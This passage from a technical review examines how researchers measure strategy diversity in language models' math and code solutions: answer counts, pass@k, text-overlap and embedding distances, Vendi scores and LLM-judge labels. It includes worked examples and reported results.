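Even with many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, few enough to count during training. Song and colleagues used the counts to reward exploration. Their simplest bonus adds a multiple of 1/√N to a rollout's advantage, where N is the number of times its answer has appeared for that problem. They left the tokens of the final answer out of the update so the policy couldn't learn to collect the bonus by just writing a different number at the end.

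This bonus helped the policy solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers did harm. A modified version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times get a positive adjustment and those seen more than four times get a negative one.

Another method, Batch, penalises each rollout according to how many others in the current batch give the same answer, without using history. In the earlier example, where three of eight rollouts are correct, each correct rollout shares its answer with two others, so its penalty is 2/8 = 0.25 before weighting. The rollout that used factoring gets the same penalty as the two that used the quadratic formula.

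The table shows average test accuracy (%) at the end of training, over three seeds.

| Model and training problems | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: UCB-Con | Pass@1: Batch | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: UCB-Con | Pass@32: Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 21.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama, harder | 19.6 | 24.2 | 22.7 | 36.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, easier | 38.1 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
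| Qwen, harder | 39.9 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Batch had the highest pass@32 in every row at the end of training. But at the best checkpoints, its pass@32 was within half a point of GRPO's, so it mainly reduced a decline late in training.

Song and colleagues also counted distinct answers within batches of eight for the Qwen model. On solved problems, GRPO and Batch both averaged 2.28. On unsolved problems, GRPO averaged 4.81 and Batch 5.39, so Batch added variety only on problems the model was still getting wrong. That variety may well be useful, since a policy that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find the right one, but it isn't evidence of more strategies among correct solutions.

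### Grouping by meaning

Semantic entropy looks like a way to discard wording and keep substance. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, designed it to show when a language model's answer can be trusted. They sample several outputs, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the texts in group c. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over texts is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers gives groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats.

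Semantic entropy groups two outputs together if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues tested for this with a small language model, whose decisions matched their own labels about 93% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 96% on another. Papamichalis and Ruane describe semantic entropy, including its use by Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, as removing surface variation at the level of the answer.

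On a mathematics problem, this test discards differences in strategy as well as wording. If one correct solution factors a quadratic equation and another uses the quadratic formula, every line of both follows from the equation. Given the problem, each solution implies the other, so under a strict reading they belong in the same group. Solutions that give different roots contradict each other and belong in different groups. Grouping by meaning therefore comes close to grouping by final answer.

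In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) define semantic entropy for mathematics by grouping responses that give the same answer. They use it to arrange training problems from easy to hard, which makes sense because a model's answers tend to vary more on problems that are hard for it. They also interpret high semantic entropy as a sign of diverse reasoning paths, but their grouping can show only that the answers differ.

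Here is what an answer count gives for three sets of eight solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0:

| Eight solutions | Distinct answers | Strategies among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, by four methods used twice each | 1 | 4 |
| All correct, by one method | 1 | 1 |
| All wrong, with eight different slips in the quadratic formula | 8 | 0 |

The slips are easy to make. Losing the sign of the 5 gives −2 and −3, adding 24 under the root instead of subtracting it gives 6 and −1, and forgetting to divide by 2 gives 6 and 4. Ranking by the number of distinct answers would put the last set of solutions first in diversity, although every solution in it attempts the same strategy.

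Wrong answers may give indirect evidence about strategies, since different strategies probably lead to different mistakes. When answers to an unsolved problem converge, the policy may have settled on one strategy, or it may be making the same mistake more consistently. Counts of distinct answers are more useful on tasks with many right answers, such as Countdown, where each answer is an arithmetic expression that shows how the solver reached the target.

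### What raises pass@k?

For independent samples, pass@k on one problem depends only on the success rate p, so strategies affect it only by changing p. Yet a fall in pass@k is the most common evidence that RLVR has narrowed a model, and researchers often treat a rise as evidence of greater diversity.

That effect can be large across a set of problems. Suppose there are two problems and two strategies, and each strategy always solves a different problem and never solves the other. A policy that uses only one strategy has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A policy that chooses between them evenly also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%. The mixture raises pass@8 because it gives every problem a nonzero success rate.

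A policy with a single unreliable strategy that succeeds half the time on each problem also has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. Its pass@k equals the mixture's for every k, so pass@k can't distinguish the two policies.

Ordinary gains in accuracy also raise pass@k. If better arithmetic lifts the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81% without any new strategy. At large k, models with very different accuracy can also have similar pass@k. On a graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 96% of problems in one attempt after prolonged RLVR, compared with 12% for its base model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

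Lucky guesses are a serious problem at such budgets. Answers on the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random on each attempt would have a pass@8192 of 99.97%. Wu and colleagues measured a pass@8192 of 93.3% on AIME 2024 for the base model and 83.3% for the trained one. Some of this ten-point gap could come from the narrowing of answers that Song and colleagues observed, because a model whose wrong answers are more scattered is more likely to hit the right number eventually. The base model doesn't guess uniformly, though, and many of its correct answers may come from sound reasoning.

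A pass@k score also doesn't show which problems a model solves. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model and its base model each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. The score could stay level in the same way if training replaced one strategy with another.

The choice of k can also change which method scores higher. Kim and No tested two methods that vary the sampling temperature and one that branches at uncertain positions. On school mathematics, all three beat GRPO at pass@1 and pass@8 but scored 0.3 to 0.9 points below it at pass@64. To check whether varied rollouts were useful during training, Kim and No tracked how often every rollout for a problem was wrong. This happened less often with their own method, REFT, than with ordinary sampling. The result rules out variety that consists only of failures, but a more accurate policy with one strategy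 would also produce this result.

Pass@k has some connection with strategies, since *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found higher pass@64 in models that retained more strategies. But this correlation comes from a few trained models, which also differed in other ways.

### Holding the number of attempts fixed

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of strategies more directly. They selected 469 problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem, a language model had proposed several strategies, and a 4-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer by at least three distinct ones. They then told other models which strategy to use and assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that covered one, two or four strategies. Because they picked the strategies at random, a single solution was equally likely to be correct however many strategies its set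 covered.

With 16 solutions per problem, the results (%) were:

| Model | Measure | One strategy | Two strategies | Four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority vote | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Majority vote | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority vote | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | pass@16 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pass@16 | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
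| GPT-4o-mini | pass@16 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 |

Using four strategies raised pass@k about as much as doubling the number of attempts. For GPT-4o-mini, eight solutions spread over four strategies had a pass@8 of 85.3%, slightly above the 83.9% for 16 solutions that all used the same strategy. Accuracy also rose by 6 to 8 points when a separate scoring model picked the best of the 16 solutions.

The direction of the pass@k result follows from the experiment's design, so only the size of the gain is informative. Suppose one strategy succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%. If we choose one at random and use it for all four attempts, they all fail with probability (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2 = 0.206. If we instead make two attempts with each strategy, all four fail with probability 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.026. The second figure is the geometric mean of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, which can't exceed their ordinary mean, so spreading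 independent attempts over strategies never lowers the expected pass@k.

The voting result is stronger evidence because it had no such guarantee. Three strategies that led to the same wrong answer could outvote one that worked. The gains suggest that wrong answers from different strategies match less often than wrong answers from the same strategy.

A trained policy, however, doesn't choose its strategy at random. In the example above, four attempts with the better strategy would succeed 99.8% of the time, and four with the mixture 97.4%. RLVR pushes a policy towards strategies that succeed, so the loss from narrowing may be smaller than in the table, at least where the policy has found the best strategy for each problem. The gains were also smaller when GPT-4o-mini proposed its own strategies. Its pass@16 rose from 84.6% with one strategy to 86.7% with four, and its majority-vote accuracy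 from 67.4% to 69.8%.

### Strategies the model can carry out

A strategy helps only if the model can execute it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to write three solutions in one response. One copy learned to use three different strategies, while the other learned to present one strategy in three formats. The copies were about equally accurate when asked for a single solution (69.0% and 68.3%).

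On problems with several strategies that the original model could carry out, the copy trained on different strategies was 11.7 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 16.1). On 30 problems whose alternative strategies worked for a stronger model but not for this one, the advantage was 3.5 points (−0.4 to 7.5). The second group is small, but the contrast supports the idea that knowing of another method isn't enough and the model must also be able to carry it out.

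It is less clear whether variety itself produced the gain. On the OlympiadBench benchmark, training on different strategies raised the average accuracy of the three solutions from 55.5% to 67.6%, but it raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution only from 65.8% to 69.8%. If different strategies had helped mainly by solving problems that one strategy alone could not, that share should have risen more. One of the control's three formats was mostly equations with little explanation, which may have made its solutions less accurate.

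### Switching after every attempt fails

In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) took problems on which every initial attempt had failed and gave the model the same number of extra attempts under different instructions. Switching to the best alternative strategy solved more of these problems than continuing with the usual strategy or sampling without guidance. Repeated failure therefore doesn't show that the model has no way to solve a problem.

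The test provides limited evidence about strategies in the sense used here, because its five strategies came from clusters in the model's internal activations and are general reasoning styles. These styles are working step by step, setting up equations, applying a formula, reasoning backwards and considering a counterfactual. In one example, the model has to find the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Applying a formula fails and working step by step succeeds, although solutions in both styles could use the same idea of separating odd numbers from even ones.

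The researchers also picked the best alternative for each problem after seeing the results. If four alternatives each had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem that the usual strategy had failed to solve, at least one would succeed on 34% of such problems, even if none was better than the usual strategy. The measured advantage may therefore be partly luck.

Their training experiment avoids the hindsight problem. They divided training rollouts between unguided attempts and attempts guided by the five strategies, then tested the trained model without guidance. It solved 26% of the held-out problems that the base model had failed 16 times, compared with 17% for GRPO with the same number of training rollouts. Training with five generic instructions, such as "make a plan" or "look for an analogy", reached 19%. Guidance towards styles already present in the model helped more than generic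 instructions did, but the test doesn't show whether the solutions to these problems used different mathematics.

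## Can text overlap and embeddings tell strategies apart?

Strategies are hard to infer from final answers, so many studies use automatic measures that compare the words, equations or embeddings of whole solutions. A good measure of strategy diversity would be unaffected by surface variation (differences in wording, notation, order or layout) and change only when the main idea changes.

### Words and equations

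An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. If G(a) is the collection of n-grams in solution a, the n-gram distance between solutions a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − |G(a) ∩ G(b)| / |G(a) ∪ G(b)|

With n = 2 and "=" counted as a word, "so x = 2" and "thus x = 2" each contain three n-grams. They share two and have four distinct n-grams in total, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Self-BLEU applies to a whole set S of N solutions. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each solution with all the others and averages the results:

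Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(sᵢ, S without sᵢ)

A high value means the solutions are alike, so researchers usually report 1 − Self-BLEU.

Another measure skips the prose and looks only at equations:

share of distinct equations = number of different equations in S / number of all equations in S

Differences in notation can distort the share of distinct equations. Suppose one solution to the quadratic contains x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and another contains x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and x = (5 ± 1)/2. Three of the four equations are distinct, so the share is 0.75. Now replace the factoring solution with one that also uses the quadratic formula but contains x² + 6 = 5x and x = 5/2 ± 1/2. If the program compares equations as written, the share rises to 1, although both solutions now use the same strategy.

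### Embedding distances and clusters

The cosine distance between two solutions is

d(a, b) = 1 − E(a)·E(b) / (‖E(a)‖ ‖E(b)‖)

where E(a) is the embedding of solution a. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Paraphrases can have similar embeddings even if they share few words, which is the main advantage over n-grams.

Researchers can also turn similarities into a count by setting a threshold. *SD-E²* (Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou, 2026) trains small models to write several attempts at a problem in one response. It goes through the attempts in order and counts an attempt as new only if its similarity to every attempt already counted is at most 0.80. The count can depend on the order. If attempt B has a similarity of 0.85 to both A and C, and A and C have a similarity of 0.75 to each other, the order A, B, C gives two distinct attempts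 and the order B, A, C gives one.

Mishra and colleagues report an average of 9.78 distinct strategies per problem on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, but they count every attempt that has both a reasoning text and an outcome, whether or not the embeddings differ. The average response had 291 tokens, which leaves at most 30 tokens per attempt. Only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter for problems with at least three workable strategies. That filter also removed problems with short solutions, so it probably missed some that have three or more strategies, but an average of nearly ten per problem is still hard to believe.

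### Comparing steps instead of whole texts

Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) tries to remove surface variation before it computes any embeddings. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model summarise each solution in three to five steps that describe the method without specific numbers. They embed every step, find the closest step in the longer list for each step in the shorter one, and average the distances:

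RPD(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The steps of the shorter list, A, are a₁ to aₘ, and the bⱼ are the steps of the longer one. If the three steps of A are at distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 from their closest matches in the longer list, RPD is the mean, 0.25. A more detailed retelling of the same solution scores low because each step of the shorter list has a close match. For the same reason, a solution that repeats all of A's steps and then adds a different idea scores zero.

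RPD spreads solutions out more than whole-text embeddings do. Across 8,986 pairs of long solutions, most whole-text cosine distances fell between 0.00 and 0.04. In a problem about finding the constant term of a sum of products of polynomials, one solution expanded everything, and another multiplied only the constant terms. Their whole-text distance was 0.015, below the median for all pairs, but their RPD was 0.259, higher than that of 87% of pairs.

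Ju and colleagues then tested several measures on 100 problems. With each measure, they selected the two solutions that scored as most different and had a language model judge whether the two used different methods.

| How the pair was chosen | Pairs judged different (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 27 |
| Whole-text embedding | 40 |
| Language model reading the summaries | 44 |
| Embedding of the whole summary | 48 |
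| RPD | 53 |

RPD beats summary embeddings by only five problems. The test also favours RPD because Qwen3-14B wrote the summaries and saw them when it served as the judge. If a summary misdescribes a solution, the mistake can affect both RPD and the judge.

The judge was also told to assume that all the solutions shared a high-level strategy and to look for differences within it. With a stricter prompt, the same model had found only one strategy among all the solutions for 58% of the problems in the pool. In a random sample of 100 problems, about 42 would then have more than one strategy, yet RPD succeeded on 53, so some of its successes probably reflect differences in execution rather than strategy.

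Text overlap and RPD can also rank models differently. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on seven sets of worked solutions, then compared the correct solutions each version wrote for moderately hard problems. The least diverse version by Self-BLEU was the third most diverse by RPD.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number of species, the ecologists' counterpart of the effective number of strategies. Their score needs only a similarity between each pair of items, so nobody has to sort the items into species first. For n solutions, put the similarities in an n × n matrix K with ones on the diagonal and find the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. They are never negative and sum to one, so they can take the place of the species' shares in the formula:

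Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all n solutions are identical and n if they have nothing in common. If two solutions had a similarity of 1 when they shared a strategy and 0 when they didn't, the eigenvalues would be the shares of the strategies, and the score would equal the effective number of strategies, but similarities between embeddings don't follow this pattern.

Suppose four solutions all use the quadratic formula, and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. One eigenvalue is (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.925 and the other three are (1 − 0.9)/4 = 0.025. The entropy is 0.349, and the Vendi score is 1.42. If the model rewords the solutions so that the similarities fall to 0.8, the first eigenvalue becomes 0.85 and the other three become 0.05. The score rises to 1.80, even though the solutions still use only one strategy.

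A set with more strategies can score lower than a set with fewer. Suppose two of the four solutions use the formula in identical words, the other two use factoring in identical words, and the similarity between a formula solution and a factoring solution is 0.8. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and two zeros, which give a score of 1.38. One strategy in four slightly different wordings scores 1.42.

If solutions with different strategies did have zero similarity, Friedman and Dieng's results imply that

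Vendi = exp(H(Z)) × Πᵤ (Vendi within strategy u)^pᵤ

where pᵤ is the share of strategy u. This is the exponential form of the earlier split of sequence entropy into strategy and wording. Two equally common strategies that each score 1.42 on their own would score 2.83 together, so wording would inflate the score even in this ideal case.

The score also grows with the number of solutions. When every pair of solutions has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 1.42 for 4 solutions, 1.76 for 16 and 2.02 for 50. Comparisons therefore need equal sample sizes.

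*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score that give more or less weight to rare items. The version of order q is (Σᵢ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), and the ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. The paper recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, for finding duplicates. Low orders suit data where small differences matter, but they could overcount strategies. The four quadratic-formula solutions with similarities of 0.9 should count as one strategy, but they score 3.47 at order 0.1, compared with 1.08 at infinite order.

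### Shared setup and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues looked for the causes of such errors in real solutions. They started with 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. People had labelled each pair as using the same strategy or different ones. Two-word distance and cosine distance both sometimes placed same-strategy pairs far apart and different-strategy pairs close together. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently, while a third used another mechanism with notation similar to the second's. Both measures placed the two discriminant solutions further apart than the second and third solutions.

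One cause is text that most solutions to a problem share, such as the restated conditions, the first steps of the setup and the format of the answer. For each word in a solution, Lee and colleagues computed the share of correct solutions to that problem that contained it, then averaged over words and solutions. The median across problems was 61.2%. This figure counts ordinary words like "the", so it overstates how much of a solution is mathematical setup. Both measures were much worse at separating strategies on problems above the median than on those below it.

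Paraphrase causes the opposite error, making solutions that share a strategy look different. Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the strategy, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These local changes moved solutions with the same strategy further apart than original solutions with different strategies. Also making the whole solution wordier or more compact added little. They reworded only the pairs that shared a strategy, so the comparison shows how easily rewording can cause this error, but not how often it does so in ordinary samples.

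The two problems can combine to give solutions with the same strategy a larger distance than solutions with different strategies. Suppose each solution has 200 two-word sequences, 160 in the setup and 40 in the part that depends on the strategy. Two solutions with identical setups and completely different strategies share 160 of 240 sequences, so their distance is 0.33. Two solutions with the same strategy in the same words, but with half the setup reworded, share 120 of 280, so their distance is 0.57.

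### From two strategies to three

To test more measures at a larger scale, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by strategy. (The next section covers how reliable such groups are.) They then formed pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered exactly one more strategy than the other, and checked how often each measure scored the more varied set higher. Random scoring would be right half the time. They used 500 pairs per problem, with solutions from three base models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 102 to 178 problems had enough solutions to compare one strategy with two, and 57 to 60 had enough to compare three with four.

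N-gram distance, Self-BLEU, distinct equations, cosine distance and RPD all did well at distinguishing sets of solutions with one strategy from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two strategies from three or three from four. The pattern was the same with sets of six solutions, with four other embedding models and on harder problems from OlympiadBench.

Part of this drop follows from the design of the test. Three of the measures average the distances between all pairs in a set, and four solutions make six pairs:

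| Comparison | Pairs with different strategies in the less varied set | Pairs with different strategies in the more varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy or two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two strategies or three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three strategies or four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The easy comparison depends on four pairs, while each harder one depends on a single pair. A noisy measure would therefore do worse on the harder comparisons even if it judged every pair equally well. Errors in the judge's grouping probably also matter more in the harder comparisons, since one wrongly split group can determine which set counts as more varied.

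Averaging is only part of the difficulty. When Lee and colleagues compared single pairs of solutions, the measures did about as well as on the easy comparison, but their performance varied widely between problems. Cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three base models, and two-word distance was the best for two of them. RPD did no better than two-word distance, despite using summaries and step matching.

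Whatever its cause, the drop is a serious limitation because many training methods change the number of strategies only slightly. For example, Fu and colleagues measured VEPO's gain with embeddings, and it was less than half a group per problem, so differences in wording or notation could account for some of it.

*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) shows that embeddings and judges can give very different measures of diversity for the same models. Once a 2-billion-parameter model solves a problem reliably, the training method prompts it for a second solution using a different approach and trains it on the second solutions that a judge accepts. During this training, the average cosine distance between correct solutions to hard MATH problems was about 0.09–0.14, compared with 0.05–0.07 for GRPO. At the end, a Claude Opus 5.5 judge counted only 0.25 more approaches per problem among the correct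 solutions, and only 0.10 more on Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark.

Some of the extra distance came from mathematical differences within a method, such as a different substitution or division into cases, and the judge also found more of these differences. The counts may understate the gain somewhat, because the new model was less accurate and so had fewer correct solutions to count. Duan and Thomson warn that embedding distance can reflect style.

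### Algorithms in code

Strategies might be easier to detect in programs than in written proofs, because programs have a stricter form. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested two measures on 100 random pairs of correct C++ programs. The first compared embeddings from CodeXEmbed, a model built for code. The second compared program dependency graphs, which record how each statement depends on values or conditions set by others. The reference was the majority vote of six language-model judges.

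The reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a measure gives a higher similarity to a randomly chosen pair with similar algorithms than to a randomly chosen pair with different ones. Random guessing scores 0.5. The embedding scored 0.709 and the dependency graphs 0.657, while individual judges scored about 0.85 against the majority of the other five. On a larger set of 700 pairs, which included more borderline cases, the embedding scored 0.686 and the graphs 0.577.

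Jangra and Muresan then fine-tuned the embedding on 14,195 pairs that language models had labelled on a four-point scale from identical to very distinct, which raised its AUC on the 700 pairs to 0.727. They used the tuned embedding to compute Vendi scores for human programs and for programs from 24 language models, with 50 samples per model for each of 1,000 problems. Human programs averaged 14.27, and the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.84.

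Sample sizes don't explain this gap, since the median problem had only about 25 human programs. Prompting a 31-billion-parameter model to write each new program differently from its earlier ones reduced the gap. The model then reached 70.5% of the human score, based on 25 correct programs each from the model and from humans.

A Vendi score of 14.27 doesn't mean that people used 14 algorithms. In a small hand-made test, the tuned embedding gave pairs of programs with different algorithms, such as quick sort and bubble sort, an average similarity of 0.65. If 25 programs all used different algorithms and every pair had that similarity, their Vendi score would be only 5.5. The hand-made pairs were in Python, so the scale may not carry over exactly, but the human score must come from much lower similarities. The many human authors' different coding habits may account for some of the difference.

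A separate test also suggests that people's programs are more diverse than models' programs. A language model labelled the general approach of each program, such as simulation or dynamic programming. For problems with two reference solutions that took different approaches, ten human programs covered both approaches 68–71% of the time. Ten ordinary samples from a model did so 25–34% of the time, depending on which of three models wrote them. This result doesn't depend on the embedding, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

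### Embeddings trained on judges' labels

The rise in AUC from 0.686 to 0.727 is partly circular, because the three language models that supplied the training labels were also among the six judges whose majority served as the reference. If the judges wrongly treated a loop and a recursive version of the same search as different algorithms, the embedding would learn to do so too, and its AUC would go up. The result on the 700 held-out test pairs shows that the embedding learned something general about the judges' decisions, but not that those decisions were right.

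The small hand-made test from Zhang and Lu (2026), *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, offers an outside check. Six pairs of programs have different text but the same behaviour, such as recursive and iterative depth-first search. Another 17 pairs reach the same result by different behaviour. The paper's own measure, BehaveSim, runs both programs in a pair and compares their intermediate states. The table shows average similarities, with gaps computed before rounding.

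| Measure | Same behaviour | Different behaviour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXEmbed | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| CodeXEmbed, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Jina code embedding | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Jina code embedding, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| BehaveSim | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The gap nearly tripled for CodeXEmbed, even though it was trained on C++ and tested on Python. For the smaller Jina model, fine-tuning improved agreement with the judges but narrowed the gap on the hand-made pairs, which could happen if the model learned the judges' quirks rather than the difference between algorithms. Jangra and Muresan suspect overfitting, but the test is too small to show whether they are right. A model can also widen the gap by spreading out all its scores, without ranking the pairs any better.

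BehaveSim, which compares programs as they run, separated the two groups best, as expected. But it needs programs with comparable intermediate states, such as sorting and search programs, and solutions to many competition problems lack these states.

### Where these measures are still useful

Text and embedding measures take little enough compute to use where a judge would be impractical. The embedding step in SD-E² added about 12% to training time compared with counting attempts. Jangra and Muresan had 1.6 million correct programs, too many for judges to compare every pair, so they used the embedding and the dependency graphs to cut a median of 185 programs per problem to 19. They then sent only the three least similar pairs to the judges. A filter like this can miss a rare algorithm in familiar-looking code, which is partly why they added five random programs per problem.

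The measures can also reveal severe collapse without a judge, because solutions that are nearly word-for-word copies almost certainly share a strategy. Lee and colleagues' easy comparison suggests that even simple overlap can often distinguish one strategy from two. A high diversity score is much weaker evidence of different strategies, because rewording can produce it.

Surface variation is worth measuring if researchers also count strategies on equal numbers of correct solutions. A rise in both measures may mean that the model is solving problems in new ways. If only the text measure rises, as it could after training that rewards unusual wording, the model has probably just found more ways to write the same solution.

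## How reliable are strategy labels given by a language-model judge?

Measures based on word overlap or embeddings often count a reworded solution as a new one. A judge, which is a language model prompted to decide which solutions share a strategy, can compare the ideas behind the wording. But a judge also makes mistakes, and researchers can check its labels only against the opinions of people, who don't always agree.

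### Three ways to use a judge

The simplest way to label strategies with a judge is to show it two solutions at a time and ask whether their strategies differ. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) does this with GPT-4o, uses the verdicts to group the solutions, and computes the entropy of the groups. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for eight solutions to 2,016 for 64. The verdicts can also be inconsistent, as when a judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

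One way to resolve such contradictions is to group all solutions linked by a chain of "same" verdicts, but a single error can then merge two strategies. Suppose eight solutions divide evenly between two strategies, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly matching each of the 16 pairs that contain one solution from each strategy. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one merges the two groups is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

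A second way is to have the judge sort all the solutions at once, which puts each solution in exactly one group. Hu and colleagues give the judge the problem and all eight rollouts in one query. The judge explains its grouping in prose, and another model converts the explanation into labels. Lee and colleagues have up to 64 solutions per problem, so they split them into chunks of at most eight and have the judge group each chunk. The judge then sorts one representative from each of these groups, and every other solution is placed in the same final group as its representative.

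The third way is to match solutions to a list of human methods. For 20 AIME problems, Hu and colleagues collected human solutions, typically three to five per problem, and merged those with the same main idea. They then matched each correct rollout to the list by hand and reported the share of listed methods that appeared in the rollouts. A list provides the same categories for every model, but it needs an extra category for valid methods that its compilers missed.

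### Defining and counting strategies

Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions use different strategies if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- **Mathematical tools:** the techniques, such as algebra or geometry.
- **Structural definitions:** how the solution sets up the problem, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
- **Representational viewpoint:** the perspective, such as coordinates or classical geometry without them.

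The number of strategies a judge counts can depend on how broadly it defines a strategy. In one problem, a triangle has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, the bisector of angle C meets AB at D, and the task is to find CD. An 8-billion-parameter model solved this correctly in six of 32 attempts. All six solutions first find that AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then use a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. A judge could count three strategies if it treats each theorem as a different tool, or one if it defines the strategy as finding the two segments and applying a standard length formula.

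Grouping these six solutions also can't reveal a strategy that none of them used. The triangle has a right angle at B, so the Pythagorean theorem gives CD = √(12² + 4²) = 4√10 directly. Four of the six solutions include the fact that the triangle is right-angled, but none uses this method.

To turn groups into a measure, Lee and colleagues use strategy coverage, or cov@N, the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct solutions. If the judge has sorted M correct solutions into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the estimate is

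cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

The fraction is the probability that a random selection of N solutions includes none from group i, as in the estimator for pass@k. Suppose five of eight correct solutions use the quadratic formula and three use factoring. Any four of them include at least one that uses the formula, but 5 of the 70 possible selections include no factoring, so cov@4 is 1 + 65/70 = 1.93. Lee and colleagues set N to 16 and sample 64 solutions per problem. They can only include problems with at least 16 correct solutions, which excludes problems the model rarely solves.

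### Checking the judge against people

Lee and colleagues tested their GPT-5.2 judge on the same 80 pairs, four per problem, they used to test word overlap and embeddings. Two of 17 annotators labelled each pair independently, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The two annotators agreed on 64 pairs (80%). The judge matched the final labels on 85% of all 80 pairs and differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 where they had agreed.

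Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lee and colleagues chose the pairs so that half shared a strategy according to their own initial labels. Chance agreement is therefore about 50%, and kappa is about 0.6 between the annotators and about 0.7 between the judge and the final labels.

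The judge's 85% and the annotators' 80% are not directly comparable, because the judge was compared with the settled labels and the annotators with each other. Both annotators matched the settled labels on the 64 pairs where they agreed, and exactly one of them did on each of the 16 pairs where they disagreed. The average annotator therefore matched the settled labels on 72 of 80 pairs, or 90%. This comparison somewhat favours the annotators, since their own labels helped to form the settled ones, but it gives no reason to think that the judge was better than a person.

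As the judge, GPT-5.2 matched the final label on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5, which also reached 85% overall but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 matched 62 of the 64 clear pairs and Claude Sonnet 5 matched 57, so Claude must have matched 11 of the disputed pairs to reach the same total. With so few disputed pairs, both models' results on them are compatible with guessing.

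The whole sample is also small. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement would run from about 76% to 91%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because four pairs from the same problem are likely to be similar in difficulty. The sample is large enough to show that the judge does much better than chance, but not that it is as reliable as a person.

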